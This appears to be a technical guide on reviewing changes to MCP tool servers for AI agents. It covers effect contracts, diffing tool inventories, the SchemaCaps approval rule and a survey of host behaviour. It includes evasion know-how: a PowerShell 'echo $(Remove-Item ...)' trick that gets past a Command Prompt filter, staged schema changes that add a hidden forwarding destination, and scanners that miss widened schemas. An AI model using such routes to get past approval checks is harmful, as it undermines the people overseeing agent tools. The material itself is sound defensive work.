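Running a tool shows what it does with a particular input. Alpha-Omega describes a version of Capslock for Rust that can run a program and record its requests to the operating system. This avoids reporting operations that never happen. But the reviewer has to trust the code enough to run it, and the run has to call the functions that matter. Alpha-Omega's tool does not isolate the program, so the reviewer would have to provide a sandbox.

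If the payment provider offers a test account, a few calls can go a long way towards resolving the two unknowns in the inventory entry for `create_refund`:

- Leave out the amount.
- Ask for a refund on a different customer's payment.
- Request the same partial refund twice.

After each call, the reviewer should look up the payment in the provider's records, because the tool's reply is only another claim. If a call times out, the refund may still have gone through, so Trofimov and Novikov keep an unknown outcome separate from a failed one.

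If the second call succeeds, it shows that the agent can refund the wrong customer. If the server rejects the call, that is weaker evidence that the agent can't, because the live account may have different settings or another input may get through. A call can also schedule an action for later, as Zhou and Zhang note, so the reviewer should keep recording for a while after the tool responds.

Outbound traffic shows where the tool sends data. It would have exposed the PDF converter the first time someone gave it a file. Encryption may hide the content, leaving the reviewer with only the destination and the amount of data. Traffic also shows only the first recipient, so if another company runs the server, the reviewer can't see where that company sends the data next.

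### Effect contracts

Each of these methods produces a different part of the picture. In their survey of access control, Zhou and Zhang propose putting the parts together in an effect contract. This is an explicit description of the resources a tool operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive the data, and what it may change in outside systems. For the refund tool it might read:

| Part | Contract for `create_refund` |
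|---|---|
| Accesses | Any payment in the live account |
| Sends | Payment number and amount |
| Recipient | The payment provider |
| Changes | Moves money from the company to whoever made the payment |
| Uncertain | Whether the provider also emails the customer |

Software could compare such a contract with the policy that someone approved, and block a call if its possible effects go beyond the policy. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

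α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives the effects that those controls allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls must not allow anything that the policy does not permit.

The requirement can go unmet even when every component works correctly. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail that doesn't limit the content or recipient. The mail service would accept the same credential for a message to Bob.

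An effect contract is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The software may block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool cannot produce, or miss a forbidden action if the contract omits an effect. A contract can also go out of date, for example if a tool starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. Checking a contract automatically requires a precise policy language, a translation that never leaves out a possible effect, and a sandbox that closes off other routes. Zhou and Zhang present effect contracts as a direction for research, so reviewers should not expect servers to supply them, but a reviewer can still write one by hand from the inventory entry.

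### Ranking the evidence

Showing that a tool can do something usually takes less evidence than showing that it cannot, since one successful call is enough. With that in mind, a reviewer can rank the evidence from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A limit enforced outside the tool, such as a credential's scopes or a network block | That the tool cannot produce an effect by that route | That no other route exists |
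| 2. An effect observed in the system it changed | That the tool can produce the effect | That it has no other effects |
| 3. The complete code of the deployed version, read by a person | What the code can do, and under which conditions | What outside services do with its requests |
| 4. The results of an automated code analysis | Which parts of the code need attention | That the tool will produce the effect, or that nothing is missing |
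| 5. A description or hint from a known author | What the author intended | That the code matches |
| 6. A description or hint from an unknown author | A possible danger to follow up | That the tool is safe |

A reviewer should still consider the lower rows of the ranking when a higher one looks reassuring. Suppose a test run shows no contact with outside companies, but the description mentions an analytics service. The run may not have triggered that service, so the reviewer should keep the possible disclosure in the entry until the code or a network rule settles whether it can happen.

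Trofimov and Novikov recommend keeping established, assumed and unknown properties apart, and an inventory can do the same. An entry is "established" only if evidence from the first three rows shows whether the effect occurs. It is "assumed" if the reviewer is relying on someone's word, and the entry should name that person or company. Otherwise, the entry is UNKNOWN, and the reviewer refers it to the person who decides on the release, with a note on what it would take to find out.

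This rule can produce a long list, especially for servers that other companies run. Removing access is often the quickest way to shorten it. If the support agent does not need refunds yet, the company can take the refund scope off the server's key, and nobody has to investigate what happens when the amount is missing. If the agent does need refunds, the company can answer most of the questions with the test account. That account may not send real emails, though, so whether the provider emails customers about a refund would stay UNKNOWN until someone asked the provider or the approver decided that it did not matter.

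## Comparing two versions

Once the reviewer has an inventory of the new version, they can compare it with the baseline. A short program can do most of the comparison. It lists the differences but does not identify which ones matter.

### The comparison as an algorithm

An inventory has one entry per operation, so comparing two versions means pairing up the entries and looking for fields that differ:

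1. Fix the baseline. Take the saved record of the last approved version, with its date and the name of the person who approved it.
2. Put both inventories into one normal form, so that entries with the same meaning also have the same text.
3. Give every entry a key that combines its server, its operation and its endpoint (the address that carries out the operation). Match entries whose keys are equal.
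4. List keys that appear only in the new inventory as additions, and keys that appear only in the baseline as removals.
5. Compare each matched pair field by field, and list every field that differs, with its old and new values.
6. Attach the evidence for both values to each difference.
7. Check the additions and removals by hand for operations that only changed their key.

If B is the baseline, N is the new inventory, and K gives the set of keys in either one, steps 4 and 5 compute

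added = K(N) \ K(B)

removed = K(B) \ K(N)

changed = {(k, f) : k ∈ K(B) ∩ K(N) and B[k][f] ≠ N[k][f]}.

The backslash means "except those in", and f is a field such as the target or the approval rule.

If a field is marked UNKNOWN in both versions, the program should report it as unresolved, not unchanged, because the actual values may differ.

*Why Diffing Your MCP Server Matters* introduces mcp-server-diff, which automates part of this comparison. The program queries two versions of a server for their tools, prompts and other offerings and shows each property that differs. According to its documentation, *MCP Server Diff*, it compares what a server advertises and does not test whether the server works correctly. The reviewer has to compare credentials, network rules and approval settings separately because the program does not cover them.

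### Normal form

The program should convert both versions to a normal form before comparing them, because a plain text comparison would otherwise report a difference whenever a developer reordered a file. To do this, it should sort the keys of every JSON object. It can also sort lists whose order has no meaning, such as the list of required arguments.

References in a schema can hide a difference between versions. A schema may define a "recipient" once and refer to that definition from ten tools. If a developer changes the definition from staff addresses to any address, all ten tools accept more addresses, although their own text stays the same. The program should replace each reference with the definition it points to, and mark any reference it cannot resolve as UNKNOWN.

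Defaults cause the most trouble. JSON Schema accepts extra arguments when a schema omits `additionalProperties`, so the normal form should include `"additionalProperties": true` in that case. It should also fill in missing hints with their MCP default values. For each optional argument, the entry should record what happens when a call leaves it out. Ameur and colleagues distinguish between a missing value, an explicit null and an empty string, since a server may treat each differently.

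*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a repository contains only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. In normal form, the `private` argument would have the entry "if omitted, public" for 1.3.0 and "if omitted, private" for 1.4.0.

A server may also set a value that has no argument. Kim and Kang found that one test release of Microsoft's Azure server opened new resources to the public network, and the next release added an argument for this with a default of "off". The older schema contains nothing to compare with the new argument, so the reviewer has to take the old value from the code or a test and add it to the baseline.

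### A short before-and-after

Suppose the support agent can look up a payment and email a receipt to the customer. Version 6 is the baseline. Version 8 renames a tool, adds refunds, and lets the agent choose where a receipt goes. In shortened form, the two inventories are:

```
BASELINE: VERSION 6

payments | read payment | GET /payments/{id}
    tool         get_payment
    payment_id   string, required
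    key scopes   read payments

mail | send receipt | POST /receipts
    tool         send_receipt
    payment_id   string, required
    to           not accepted; server uses customer's address

NEW: VERSION 8

payments | read payment | GET /payments/{id}
    tool         lookup_payment
    payment_id   string, required
    key scopes   read payments, create refunds

payments | refund payment | POST /refunds
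    tool         create_refund
    payment_id   string, required
    amount       integer, at least 1; if omitted, UNKNOWN
    key scopes   read payments, create refunds

mail | send receipt | POST /receipts
    tool         send_receipt
    payment_id   string, required
    to           any string; if omitted, customer's address
```

The program gives each difference a type:

| Type | Operation | Field | Before | After | Evidence |
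|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Read payment | Tool name | `get_payment` | `lookup_payment` | Saved tool lists |
| Changed | Read payment | Key scopes | Read payments | Read payments, create refunds | Dated exports from the provider's dashboard |
| Added | Refund payment | Whole entry | None | `create_refund` | New tool list; file and line of the function |
| Unresolved | Refund payment | Omitted amount | None | UNKNOWN | No test yet |
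| Changed | Send receipt | `to` | Not accepted | Any string | Saved tool lists |

If the program had matched tools by name, it would have reported `get_payment` as removed and `lookup_payment` as new. The server uses one key for everything, so the wider scopes appear even under an operation that only reads payments. The last row comes from a single new argument, but an agent could use it to send a customer's receipt to a stranger.

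### Matching tools that have moved or changed shape

A tool's name is a poor key because the same name can later refer to something else. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers that had published more than one version in the official MCP registry and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover. In both cases, the agent's data now goes to another machine. If the key includes the endpoint, the comparison shows the move as a removal and an addition, which someone then has to review.

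Version numbers are also unreliable. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed recorded calls to tools on 16 servers, and seven tools responded differently than in the recordings, though no server's version number had changed.

The program will sometimes fail to match two entries that belong together, and the reviewer will then spend time checking an old operation as if it were new. A wrong match is worse, because a new operation can then pass as a small edit to an old one. When it is unclear whether two entries belong together, the reviewer should leave them unmatched.

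A renamed tool keeps its server, operation and endpoint, so the keys match and only the name differs. The risk is that the host's settings may refer to tools by name. VS Code, for example, stores a user's approvals under the tool's identifier, according to Ameur and colleagues. Losing a stored approval is harmless, because the user only has to answer the prompt again. But a rule that blocks the old name, or requires confirmation for it, may also stop working, so the reviewer should search the settings for the old name.

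When a developer splits one tool in two, the reviewer should compare each new tool with the whole old tool. Suppose `manage_order` could both show and cancel orders, and every call needed approval. The developer replaces it with `view_order` and `cancel_order`, and removes the approval step to make lookups faster. Neither operation is new, but the agent may now be able to cancel orders without approval.

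Merging two tools can create combinations that neither tool allowed. Suppose one tool sends delivery notices to customers and another sends sales reports to staff. A developer merges them into `send_message`, which takes a document and a recipient. The old tools allowed two pairings:

{(notice, customer), (report, staff)}.

The new tool allows four:

{notice, report} × {customer, staff}.

The agent can now send a sales report to a customer. Checking the document and recipient arguments separately would miss this, because every document and every recipient was already in the baseline. The reviewer has to compare the permitted combinations as well as the values.

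A tool that moves to another server may keep its name, schema and description. If a company replaces its own PDF converter with an outside service, another company receives the files and holds the logs. The reviewer should record the new destination and check which credential the new server uses.

A generic tool can gain a new mode without any visible change to its definition. If Stripe added a method to `stripe_api_write`, the comparison would still show it as an addition, because the inventory lists each method separately. For a shell, the reviewer compares the outer limits recorded for each version.

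### How tool definitions change in practice

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 515 MCP servers published on npm, covering 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The researchers also tracked servers on Smithery, a hosting platform.

They sorted the changes into 18 patterns, although two of these have the same definition. The same six patterns were the most common on npm and on Smithery:

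| Pattern | What a reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|
| New wording in a tool's description | Whether the code changed as well |
| New tool | What it does, with which credential, and to what |
| New wording in an argument's description | Whether the server now treats the same value differently |
| New optional argument | What it controls, and what happens if a call omits it |
| One tool replaced by another | Whether the old tool's limits and approvals still apply |
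| New tool description together with a new optional argument | What the argument controls |

On npm, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. On Smithery, changes to arguments were more common, perhaps because operators of running services avoid larger changes. Less common changes included removing an argument, adding a required one, and tightening or loosening the limits on an argument's values.

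The taxonomy puts tightening and loosening in the same pattern, although only loosening is likely to give an agent more power. This grouping suits the study's purpose, which was to test how well agents perform when their tools change. The researchers had a language model modify 123 servers over five rounds, then gave 12 models 201 tasks with both the original and the modified tools. GPT-5.4's average score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10.

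In one failed task, a train-ticket search had gained optional minimum and maximum prices. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. This change made the task fail but gave the agent no new authority, whereas a new refund tool could give it new authority without making any task fail. A reviewer therefore can't use the benchmark's scores to identify dangerous changes, and the benchmark's patterns don't cover credentials, endpoints or approval rules.

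The number of changes is usually manageable. Ameur and colleagues counted 907 added tools and 1,197 changed schemas across their 565 pairs of successive releases, an average of fewer than four differences per pair. But some changes come in large clusters. For example, one server for controlling mobile devices added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools.

### AgentRiskBOM

Tool definitions make up only part of an inventory. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a record that covers the rest as well. The name refers to the bill of materials in software security, a list of the components in a program. Their version has ten groups of fields:

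| Group | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version, where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the prompts, control over changes, trusted sources of input |
| Tools | Source, definition, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
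| Orchestration | Framework, maximum number of steps, code and network access, sandbox |
| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, highest tool tier, approvals, emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, how identity passes between agents |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved data, approvals and memory changes |
| Provenance | What generated the record, when, and from which version of the code |

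A field can also contain "unknown" or "not applicable", or take its value from another document. By the researchers' count, the format covers 14 of 16 kinds of information, while existing bills of materials for software and AI models cover at most two. However, the researchers chose the 16 kinds themselves, and most concern agents, which the older formats were not designed to describe.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands and the more general AutoGPT. They then altered each record in up to three randomly chosen ways, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

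The perfect result shows only that the program can compare the fields it was given, because the researchers made the changes directly in the records. If a developer adds a refund tool and nobody updates the record, the old and new records are identical and the program reports no change. Dutta and Moharir claim complete recall only for changes that the record represents, and they note that the method depends on accurate declarations.

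A harder test would be to change the agents' code and settings, have someone collect the records again from scratch, and count how many of the changes appear in the output. A reviewer can run a small version of this test by confirming that the comparison lists the harmless tool from the inventory's completeness check as an addition.

The program also gives each agent a risk score out of 100. The score depends on the agent's autonomy, its highest tool tier, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, how long its memory lasts, and weaknesses in its controls, such as missing approvals or logs. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0. Seven of the 13 agents had both high autonomy and a tool in the upper risk tiers.

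To check the score, the researchers built another scorer that uses penalties and different weights. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. The result was 0.73. With 13 agents and no ties, this corresponds to a typical difference of nearly three places. The scorers agreed less about labels such as "Moderate" and "High", which matched for only 46% of the agents, or 6 of the 13. Both scorers also work from the same records, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the scores predict harm.

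A company should therefore be reluctant to approve a release just because its label stayed the same. The score can also miss an important addition. If an agent already has a tool in the highest tier, adding another leaves the "highest tool tier" unchanged. The list of differences still includes the new tool, so the reviewer should work from the list and use the score, at most, to decide which agents to review first.

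### Choosing the baseline

The usual baseline is the last approved record, but some software offers others. MCP Server Diff can compare a developer's branch with a tagged version, any chosen revision, or the merge base, which is the last revision that the branch shares with the main code. Comparing with the merge base shows what one developer changed. But if an unreviewed tool has already reached the main code, it is on both sides of the comparison and does not show up as a difference. For a release review, the baseline should be the tag of the last approved version.

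Small changes can add up to a large one even if someone approves every release. Suppose the refund limit rises from $50 to $75, then $110, then $160. Each increase is at most half of the previous limit and has a sensible reason, such as a more expensive product. After three approvals the limit has more than tripled, and nobody may have considered whether the agent should be able to refund $160 on its own.

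Ameur and colleagues describe a two-step way to hide an increase in what a tool can do. Suppose version 1 of a reporting tool rejects any argument that its schema does not name. Version 2 accepts unnamed arguments, and version 3 names one of them, `forward_to`, which sends the report to another address. Version 3 accepts no arguments that version 2 would reject, but it has a destination for data that version 1 lacked. The researchers' method compares each release with the schema the user last approved, so it would still stop version 3 if the user had approved only version 1.

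They also proved that a chain of updates is safe in this respect if every step is. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of permitted values in three versions, then

S₁ ⊆ S₀ and S₂ ⊆ S₁ imply S₂ ⊆ S₀.

The proof covers only updates that add no permitted values. Once a person approves an increase, the larger set becomes the new starting point, so the proof puts no limit on a series of approved increases like the one in the refund example. Such a series would also be unlimited under a stricter rule such as exact pinning, which requires approval for every change to a definition, even a reworded sentence.

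The reviewer should compare the current version with both the last approved record and the last full review, when someone read the whole inventory and not just the differences. The comparison with the full review produces a longer list, but most of its rows already have an approval. The approver then has to decide whether the total change would have been acceptable as a single proposal. If nobody can tell, another full review is due.

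Both comparisons need saved records, which may be impossible to reconstruct later. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. Running the old software again may not work either. Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 packages with their histories, but had only 515 servers left after removing those they could not deploy. Ameur and colleagues had more success by installing each release with the supporting packages available on its publication date, and got answers from 604 of 657 releases. But restarting a server doesn't reveal which scopes its key previously had or which calls needed approval, so the company should save those settings with the tool list each time it approves a release. A program such as mcpact can save a server's tool list to a file and later compare a running server with it.

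## When a changed tool definition grants more authority

Many differences between two versions will be changes to the input schema of an already approved tool. The reviewer has to work out which changes need a new approval decision, and the size of a change is little help.

For example, Desktop Commander's `execute_command` gained an optional `shell` argument in version 0.1.35. The release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present the argument as a convenience that lets Windows users switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt.

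Suppose a company allows its agent to run `echo`, which prints text, as long as the line contains none of the symbols that Command Prompt uses to chain commands or write to files. The rule allows `echo $(Remove-Item report.txt)`, which is harmless in Command Prompt because it prints the text as it stands. PowerShell, however, first runs the part in brackets, which deletes the file. Once the agent can choose PowerShell, the same rule no longer protects the file.

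Blocking the `shell` argument would not be enough. The same release added a configuration tool, `set_config_value`, that can change the default shell.

### Compatibility and authority

A programmer who changes a schema usually asks whether old calls still work. A reviewer needs to ask whether the agent can now do more. Ameur and colleagues call the first property compatibility. They call an increase in what an approval lets the agent do "amplification". A change can have either property without the other:

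| | The agent gains nothing | The agent gains something |
|---|---|---|
| Every old call still works | An argument gets a clearer description | `execute_command` gains an optional `shell` |
| Some old calls fail | An optional argument becomes required | `send_receipt` gains a required `to` address |

Developers tend to describe such changes in terms of compatibility. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe adding optional arguments as a way to increase flexibility without breaking existing calls. Their example is a weather tool that gained arguments for the temperature unit and the number of days. The change in Desktop Commander has the same form, but a choice of temperature unit doesn't need anyone's approval.

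Browsers already make this distinction for extensions. Ameur and colleagues note that a browser disables an extension if an update adds a permission, even if the extension still works.

### The SchemaCaps rule

SchemaCaps is a rule that a host can use to decide whether an old approval still covers a changed tool. The host compares the values that the old and new schemas allow, and refers the decision to a person if the new schema allows more.

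Ameur and colleagues call a tool argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the action affects, where data goes, whose account the tool uses, or how the action runs. Search filters, page sizes and ordinary text don't count. Read literally, the definition also excludes refund amounts, although a reviewer would want to know if the maximum refund rose from $50 to $500.

The host can keep its own list of which arguments are authority-bearing and which are harmless. It never takes these labels from the server, since a malicious server could label a dangerous argument harmless. Any argument missing from the list counts as authority-bearing. By default there is no list, so the host treats every argument, including a refund amount, as authority-bearing. The researchers call this default "label-free" mode.

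The rule works with effective values, because a call can leave an argument out. The effective value is the one in the call, if there is one, and otherwise the default that the schema declares. If there is neither, the effective value is ⊥, which means that the server decides. For the refund tool, the possible effective values of `amount` are

{⊥, 1, 2, 3, …}.

If a schema doesn't name an argument and rejects all unnamed ones, that argument's only effective value is ⊥. If the schema accepts unnamed arguments, the agent could already send any value, so naming the argument later usually adds nothing under the rule. Approving such a schema therefore also approves arguments that the developer has not thought of yet. JSON Schema accepts unnamed arguments by default, so before approving a tool for the first time, a reviewer should ask the developer to make its schema reject them.

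Let V(S) be the set of all combinations of effective values that schema S allows for the authority-bearing arguments, along with any unnamed ones. An update is non-amplifying if

V(new) ⊆ V(old).

Compatibility is an inclusion in the opposite direction, between sets of whole calls:

calls(old) ⊆ calls(new).

When a server publishes a changed definition, the host applies the rule in these steps:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed, meaning the command that starts it or the name it reports.
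2. Suspend the tool if the host's own list now marks an argument harmless that the approval treated as authority-bearing.
3. Suspend the tool if a hint has become more serious, for example because the tool is no longer marked read-only.
4. Keep the approval if the input schema is identical, so that only the title or description has changed.
5. Suspend the tool if the old schema makes some arguments depend on others, or if the host can't resolve a reference in the schema.
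6. Look at each argument in either schema, except those marked harmless. Suspend the tool if an argument is new and the old schema rejected unnamed arguments, or if the new schema has begun to accept them. Also suspend it if an argument has become optional, has begun to accept null, has a different default, or has disappeared although it was required or had a default. The same applies if the old schema limited the values of unnamed arguments and a newly named one goes beyond that limit.
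7. For each of these arguments, check that the new set of effective values lies inside the old set. Suspend the tool unless the answer is a definite yes.
8. If the tool has passed every check, keep the approval, store the new schema for the next comparison and add a signed entry to the log.

While a tool is suspended, the host hides it from the model and refuses calls to it. A person can approve the new version, reject it, or approve it with a tighter policy on its arguments. For `execute_command`, the policy might accept only calls that omit `shell` or set it to `bash`. If a later release removes the added authority, the host lifts the suspension without asking for approval.

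A research prototype that sits between a host and a server added about half a millisecond to each call. Deciding whether to suspend a changed tool took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 10.5 seconds.

### Three changes worked by hand

A reviewer can apply the same test to a row of the comparison by writing down the old and new sets of effective values, without special software.

**A new argument.** The old `execute_command` rejected unnamed arguments, so `shell` had one possible effective value:

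old = {⊥}, new = {⊥} ∪ {all strings}.

The host suspends the tool at step 6 because the string `powershell` is in the new set but not in the old one, even though every old call still works. The `to` argument in version 8 of the support agent is a similar change, because it lets the agent choose the address, which the server used to choose.

**A longer list of choices.** Suppose a tool called `deploy` requires an argument `env`, which names the environment where new software will run. The old version accepts only "test", and the new one also accepts "production":

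old = {test}, new = {test, production}.

The host suspends the tool at step 7. Again, every old call still works, but the agent could previously break a test system and can now break the one customers use.

**An optional argument made required.** Suppose the next version of `create_refund` requires an amount:

old = {⊥, 1, 2, 3, …}, new = {1, 2, 3, …}.

The new set is a subset of the old one, so the host keeps the approval without asking. A developer would call this a breaking change because calls that omit the amount now fail, but the agent has only lost the option of leaving the refund amount to the server. The opposite change, from required to optional, would add ⊥ to the set, and the host would suspend the tool.

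Set inclusion doesn't distinguish dangerous values from safe ones, so the host can also ask about an update that makes a tool safer. Kim and Kang describe an Azure release that replaced always-on public access with an argument that defaults to "off". If the old schema rejected arguments it didn't list, the host would suspend the tool, even though public access was already on and "off" is the only new option. A reviewer who has recorded what the old server did can settle such a case in seconds.

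### Arguments that depend on each other

Checking each argument separately can miss a widening. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a schema that requires either `id` or `full_path`. The old schema allows three combinations:

{(id, ⊥), (⊥, path), (id, path)}.

If a developer drops the requirement that a call include at least one of the two arguments, a call can omit both. Neither argument has a new value, because a call could already omit either one, but the server's code now determines what the tool acts on when both are missing. If the tool deletes files, the reviewer will want to know what it deletes when the call names no file.

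Checking arguments one at a time is safe if the old schema allowed every combination of its values. For two arguments, with V₁ and V₂ as their separate sets of values, the reasoning is

V(new) ⊆ V₁(new) × V₂(new) ⊆ V₁(old) × V₂(old) = V(old).

The first inclusion always holds, and the host checks the second. The final equality fails in the example because the old schema ruled out one of the four combinations. At step 5, the host therefore searches the old schema for keywords such as `anyOf`, `oneOf`, `if` and `not`, and asks a person if it finds one that affects the arguments it has to check.

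Such schemas may become more common. A Model Context Protocol proposal would allow `anyOf`, `oneOf` and `allOf` at the top level of an input schema, and Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July 2026 release supports the newer version of JSON Schema that includes them. In data that mostly predates this release, Ameur and colleagues found only 20 changes that their check could not decide. If developers use these keywords more, hosts that follow the rule will have to ask more often, including about trivial changes.

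### Widenings in published servers

To find out whether compatible updates really do widen tools, Ameur and colleagues studied MCP's official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that ran locally and would list their tools without a real login. They sampled releases from January 2025 to September 2026, with at most 20 per package, and compared the tool lists of successive ones. This was the study of 604 releases from 39 packages that showed how little version numbers reveal. Its results differ sharply between the two groups:

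| | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases | 337 | 228 | 565 |
| Changed input schemas | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| Changes that kept every old call valid | 63 | 517 | 580 |
| Compatible changes that also widened something | 34 | 378 | 412 |
| Compatible changes to an argument with a suspicious name | 0 | 84 | 84 |

The 412 widenings took several forms, and some combined more than one. In 167, a schema that rejected arguments it didn't list added one to its list. In 134, an argument accepted more values. In 129, a schema began to accept arguments it didn't list, so the reviewer has no name or description to judge.

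For the last row, a program looked for argument names that suggested authority, such as those containing "url". The researchers then checked by hand, confirming 66 of the 84 changes and finding 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76.

Two packages account for 62 of the 84 suspicious changes. One is the server for mobile devices that changed 37 tools in the same way. The other, which tracks software errors, added an argument for a regional address to 15 tools. The 84 changes are 14.5% of all compatible changes, but that share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% when the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the same packages. It is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular server will do.

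Other kinds of change are also concentrated in a few servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study of the MCP registry by Bharti in which the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the recorded changes. If a few servers produce most of the changes, a company may avoid a lot of reviewing by replacing one of them or updating it less often.

The individual cases are more useful to a reviewer than the percentages. The researchers picked six that they had verified by hand:

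| Server | Change | What it lets the agent influence |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop Commander | New argument `shell` | Which program interprets a command |
| Desktop Commander | New argument `isUrl` | How the tool carries out a request |
| Firecrawl | New argument `webhookUrl` | Which address receives data |
| GitLab | New argument `target_project_id` | Which project the action affects |
| Sentry | New argument `regionUrl` | Which regional server the tool contacts |
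| Notion | `parent` accepts unnamed fields | Unknown from the schema |

SchemaCaps suspended all six changes, which a host that checked only compatibility would have accepted without asking for approval. For this test, the researchers replayed saved tool lists without running the servers, so the results show how a host would respond but not what an agent would have done with the new arguments.

### The cost of each rule

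The simplest alternative is exact pinning, in which the host stores a fingerprint of the definition the user approved and asks for approval again whenever the fingerprint changes. Glama's *mcp-context-protector* describes a program that does this for server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas, and blocks calls until the user approves the change. The program wraps the server, so neither the server nor the host has to change. ETDI, another proposal, has developers sign each version of a definition. The signature also shows who published the definition, but Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) notes that signing requires a key management system, which MCP servers don't need today.

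Ameur and colleagues counted how often each rule would have asked a person to approve an existing tool again during the pilot:

| Rule | Re-approvals | Changes that get through without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Changes behind an identical definition |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | The same, plus new titles and descriptions |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 | The same, plus schema changes that add no permitted values |
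| Compatibility | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |
| SchemaCaps with labels guessed from names | 413 | Widenings of arguments with innocent names |

The label-free version of SchemaCaps produces 645 questions, only 28 more than the compatibility check, but most of them concern different changes. At least 412 are about updates that the compatibility check accepts. Of the 617 questions from the compatibility check, 394 are about changes that SchemaCaps accepts, usually because the new schema is stricter. Those 394 questions concern broken calls rather than new powers.

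The reduction in questions falls from 46% to 26% for a whole release, because every rule also triggers a question for each of the 907 new tools in the sample. With these included, label-free SchemaCaps produces 1,552 questions and schema pinning produces 2,104.

A simpler rule would be to refer a change to a person unless the old schema already accepted every call that the new one accepts. This rule needs no special treatment of defaults, but in the pilot it produced 693 questions and still accepted 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have referred to a person. SchemaCaps classified 7 of these as widenings and could not decide the other 15. The simpler rule can miss a widening when a default changes. For example, if the default recipient of a report changes from the team to the whole company, the schema accepts the same calls as before, but a call that omits the recipient now sends the report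 to more people.

Pinning is a reasonable choice despite the extra questions, because it is easy to understand and the host doesn't have to reason about schemas. It also stops changes that SchemaCaps ignores by design. For example, a developer can change what a tool does and publish the new code with a stricter schema or a reworded description. SchemaCaps leaves the approval in place, while a full pin gives someone a reason to check the change. A new description can matter even if the code is the same, because descriptions affect when and how a model uses a tool.

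The argument against pinning is that it blocks a lot of harmless work. Kim and Kang tested this with six calls that a model had written before the server's version changed. On the new version, three would still have had their intended private result, and the other three would have made something public. Exact pinning blocked all six, while approving the release as a whole let all six run. A method that analysed the effects of each call blocked only the three that would have made something public. The test was tiny, and the method depends on people reviewing a profile of each server's code beforehand.

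A release review can combine the two rules. A full pin works well for listing the changes, because the reviewer reads the list only once per release and can skim the reworded descriptions. The reviewer can then use the SchemaCaps test to sort the list, with widened arguments at the top and stricter schemas at the bottom.

### What existing hosts do

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products to see what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. For the products they could run, they set up a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files it could read and added a `webhookUrl` argument, but kept the same name and description. They then made a call that only the new schema allowed.

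| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python developer kits | Test and source code | Use the new definition without comparing it |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Uses it silently; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which is stored under the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
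| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | The researchers could not tell |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Test and source code | Gives no warning, because it compares only descriptions |

The researchers could determine how six of the eight products behave, and none of those six asked for a new approval. However, three of the eight are kits for building hosts, so a company that uses one can add its own check.

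The result for mcp-scan shows why a reviewer should check what a "pin" covers. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* presents tool pinning as a defence against servers that change their tools after approval, but specifically mentions changes to descriptions. The new `webhookUrl` argument in the test did not change the description, so mcp-scan did not detect it. Its developers removed pinning in version 0.4.6.

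ChatGPT was not in the survey, and its business version is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, once an administrator has approved a server, ChatGPT uses a frozen copy of its tools and inputs until an administrator reviews and publishes an update. In enterprise and education workspaces, new actions are off by default, and the administrator can see a list of changes to existing ones. A new `shell` argument would not reach the model until an administrator had a chance to notice it. But the frozen copy covers only the definition, and calls still run the server's current code.

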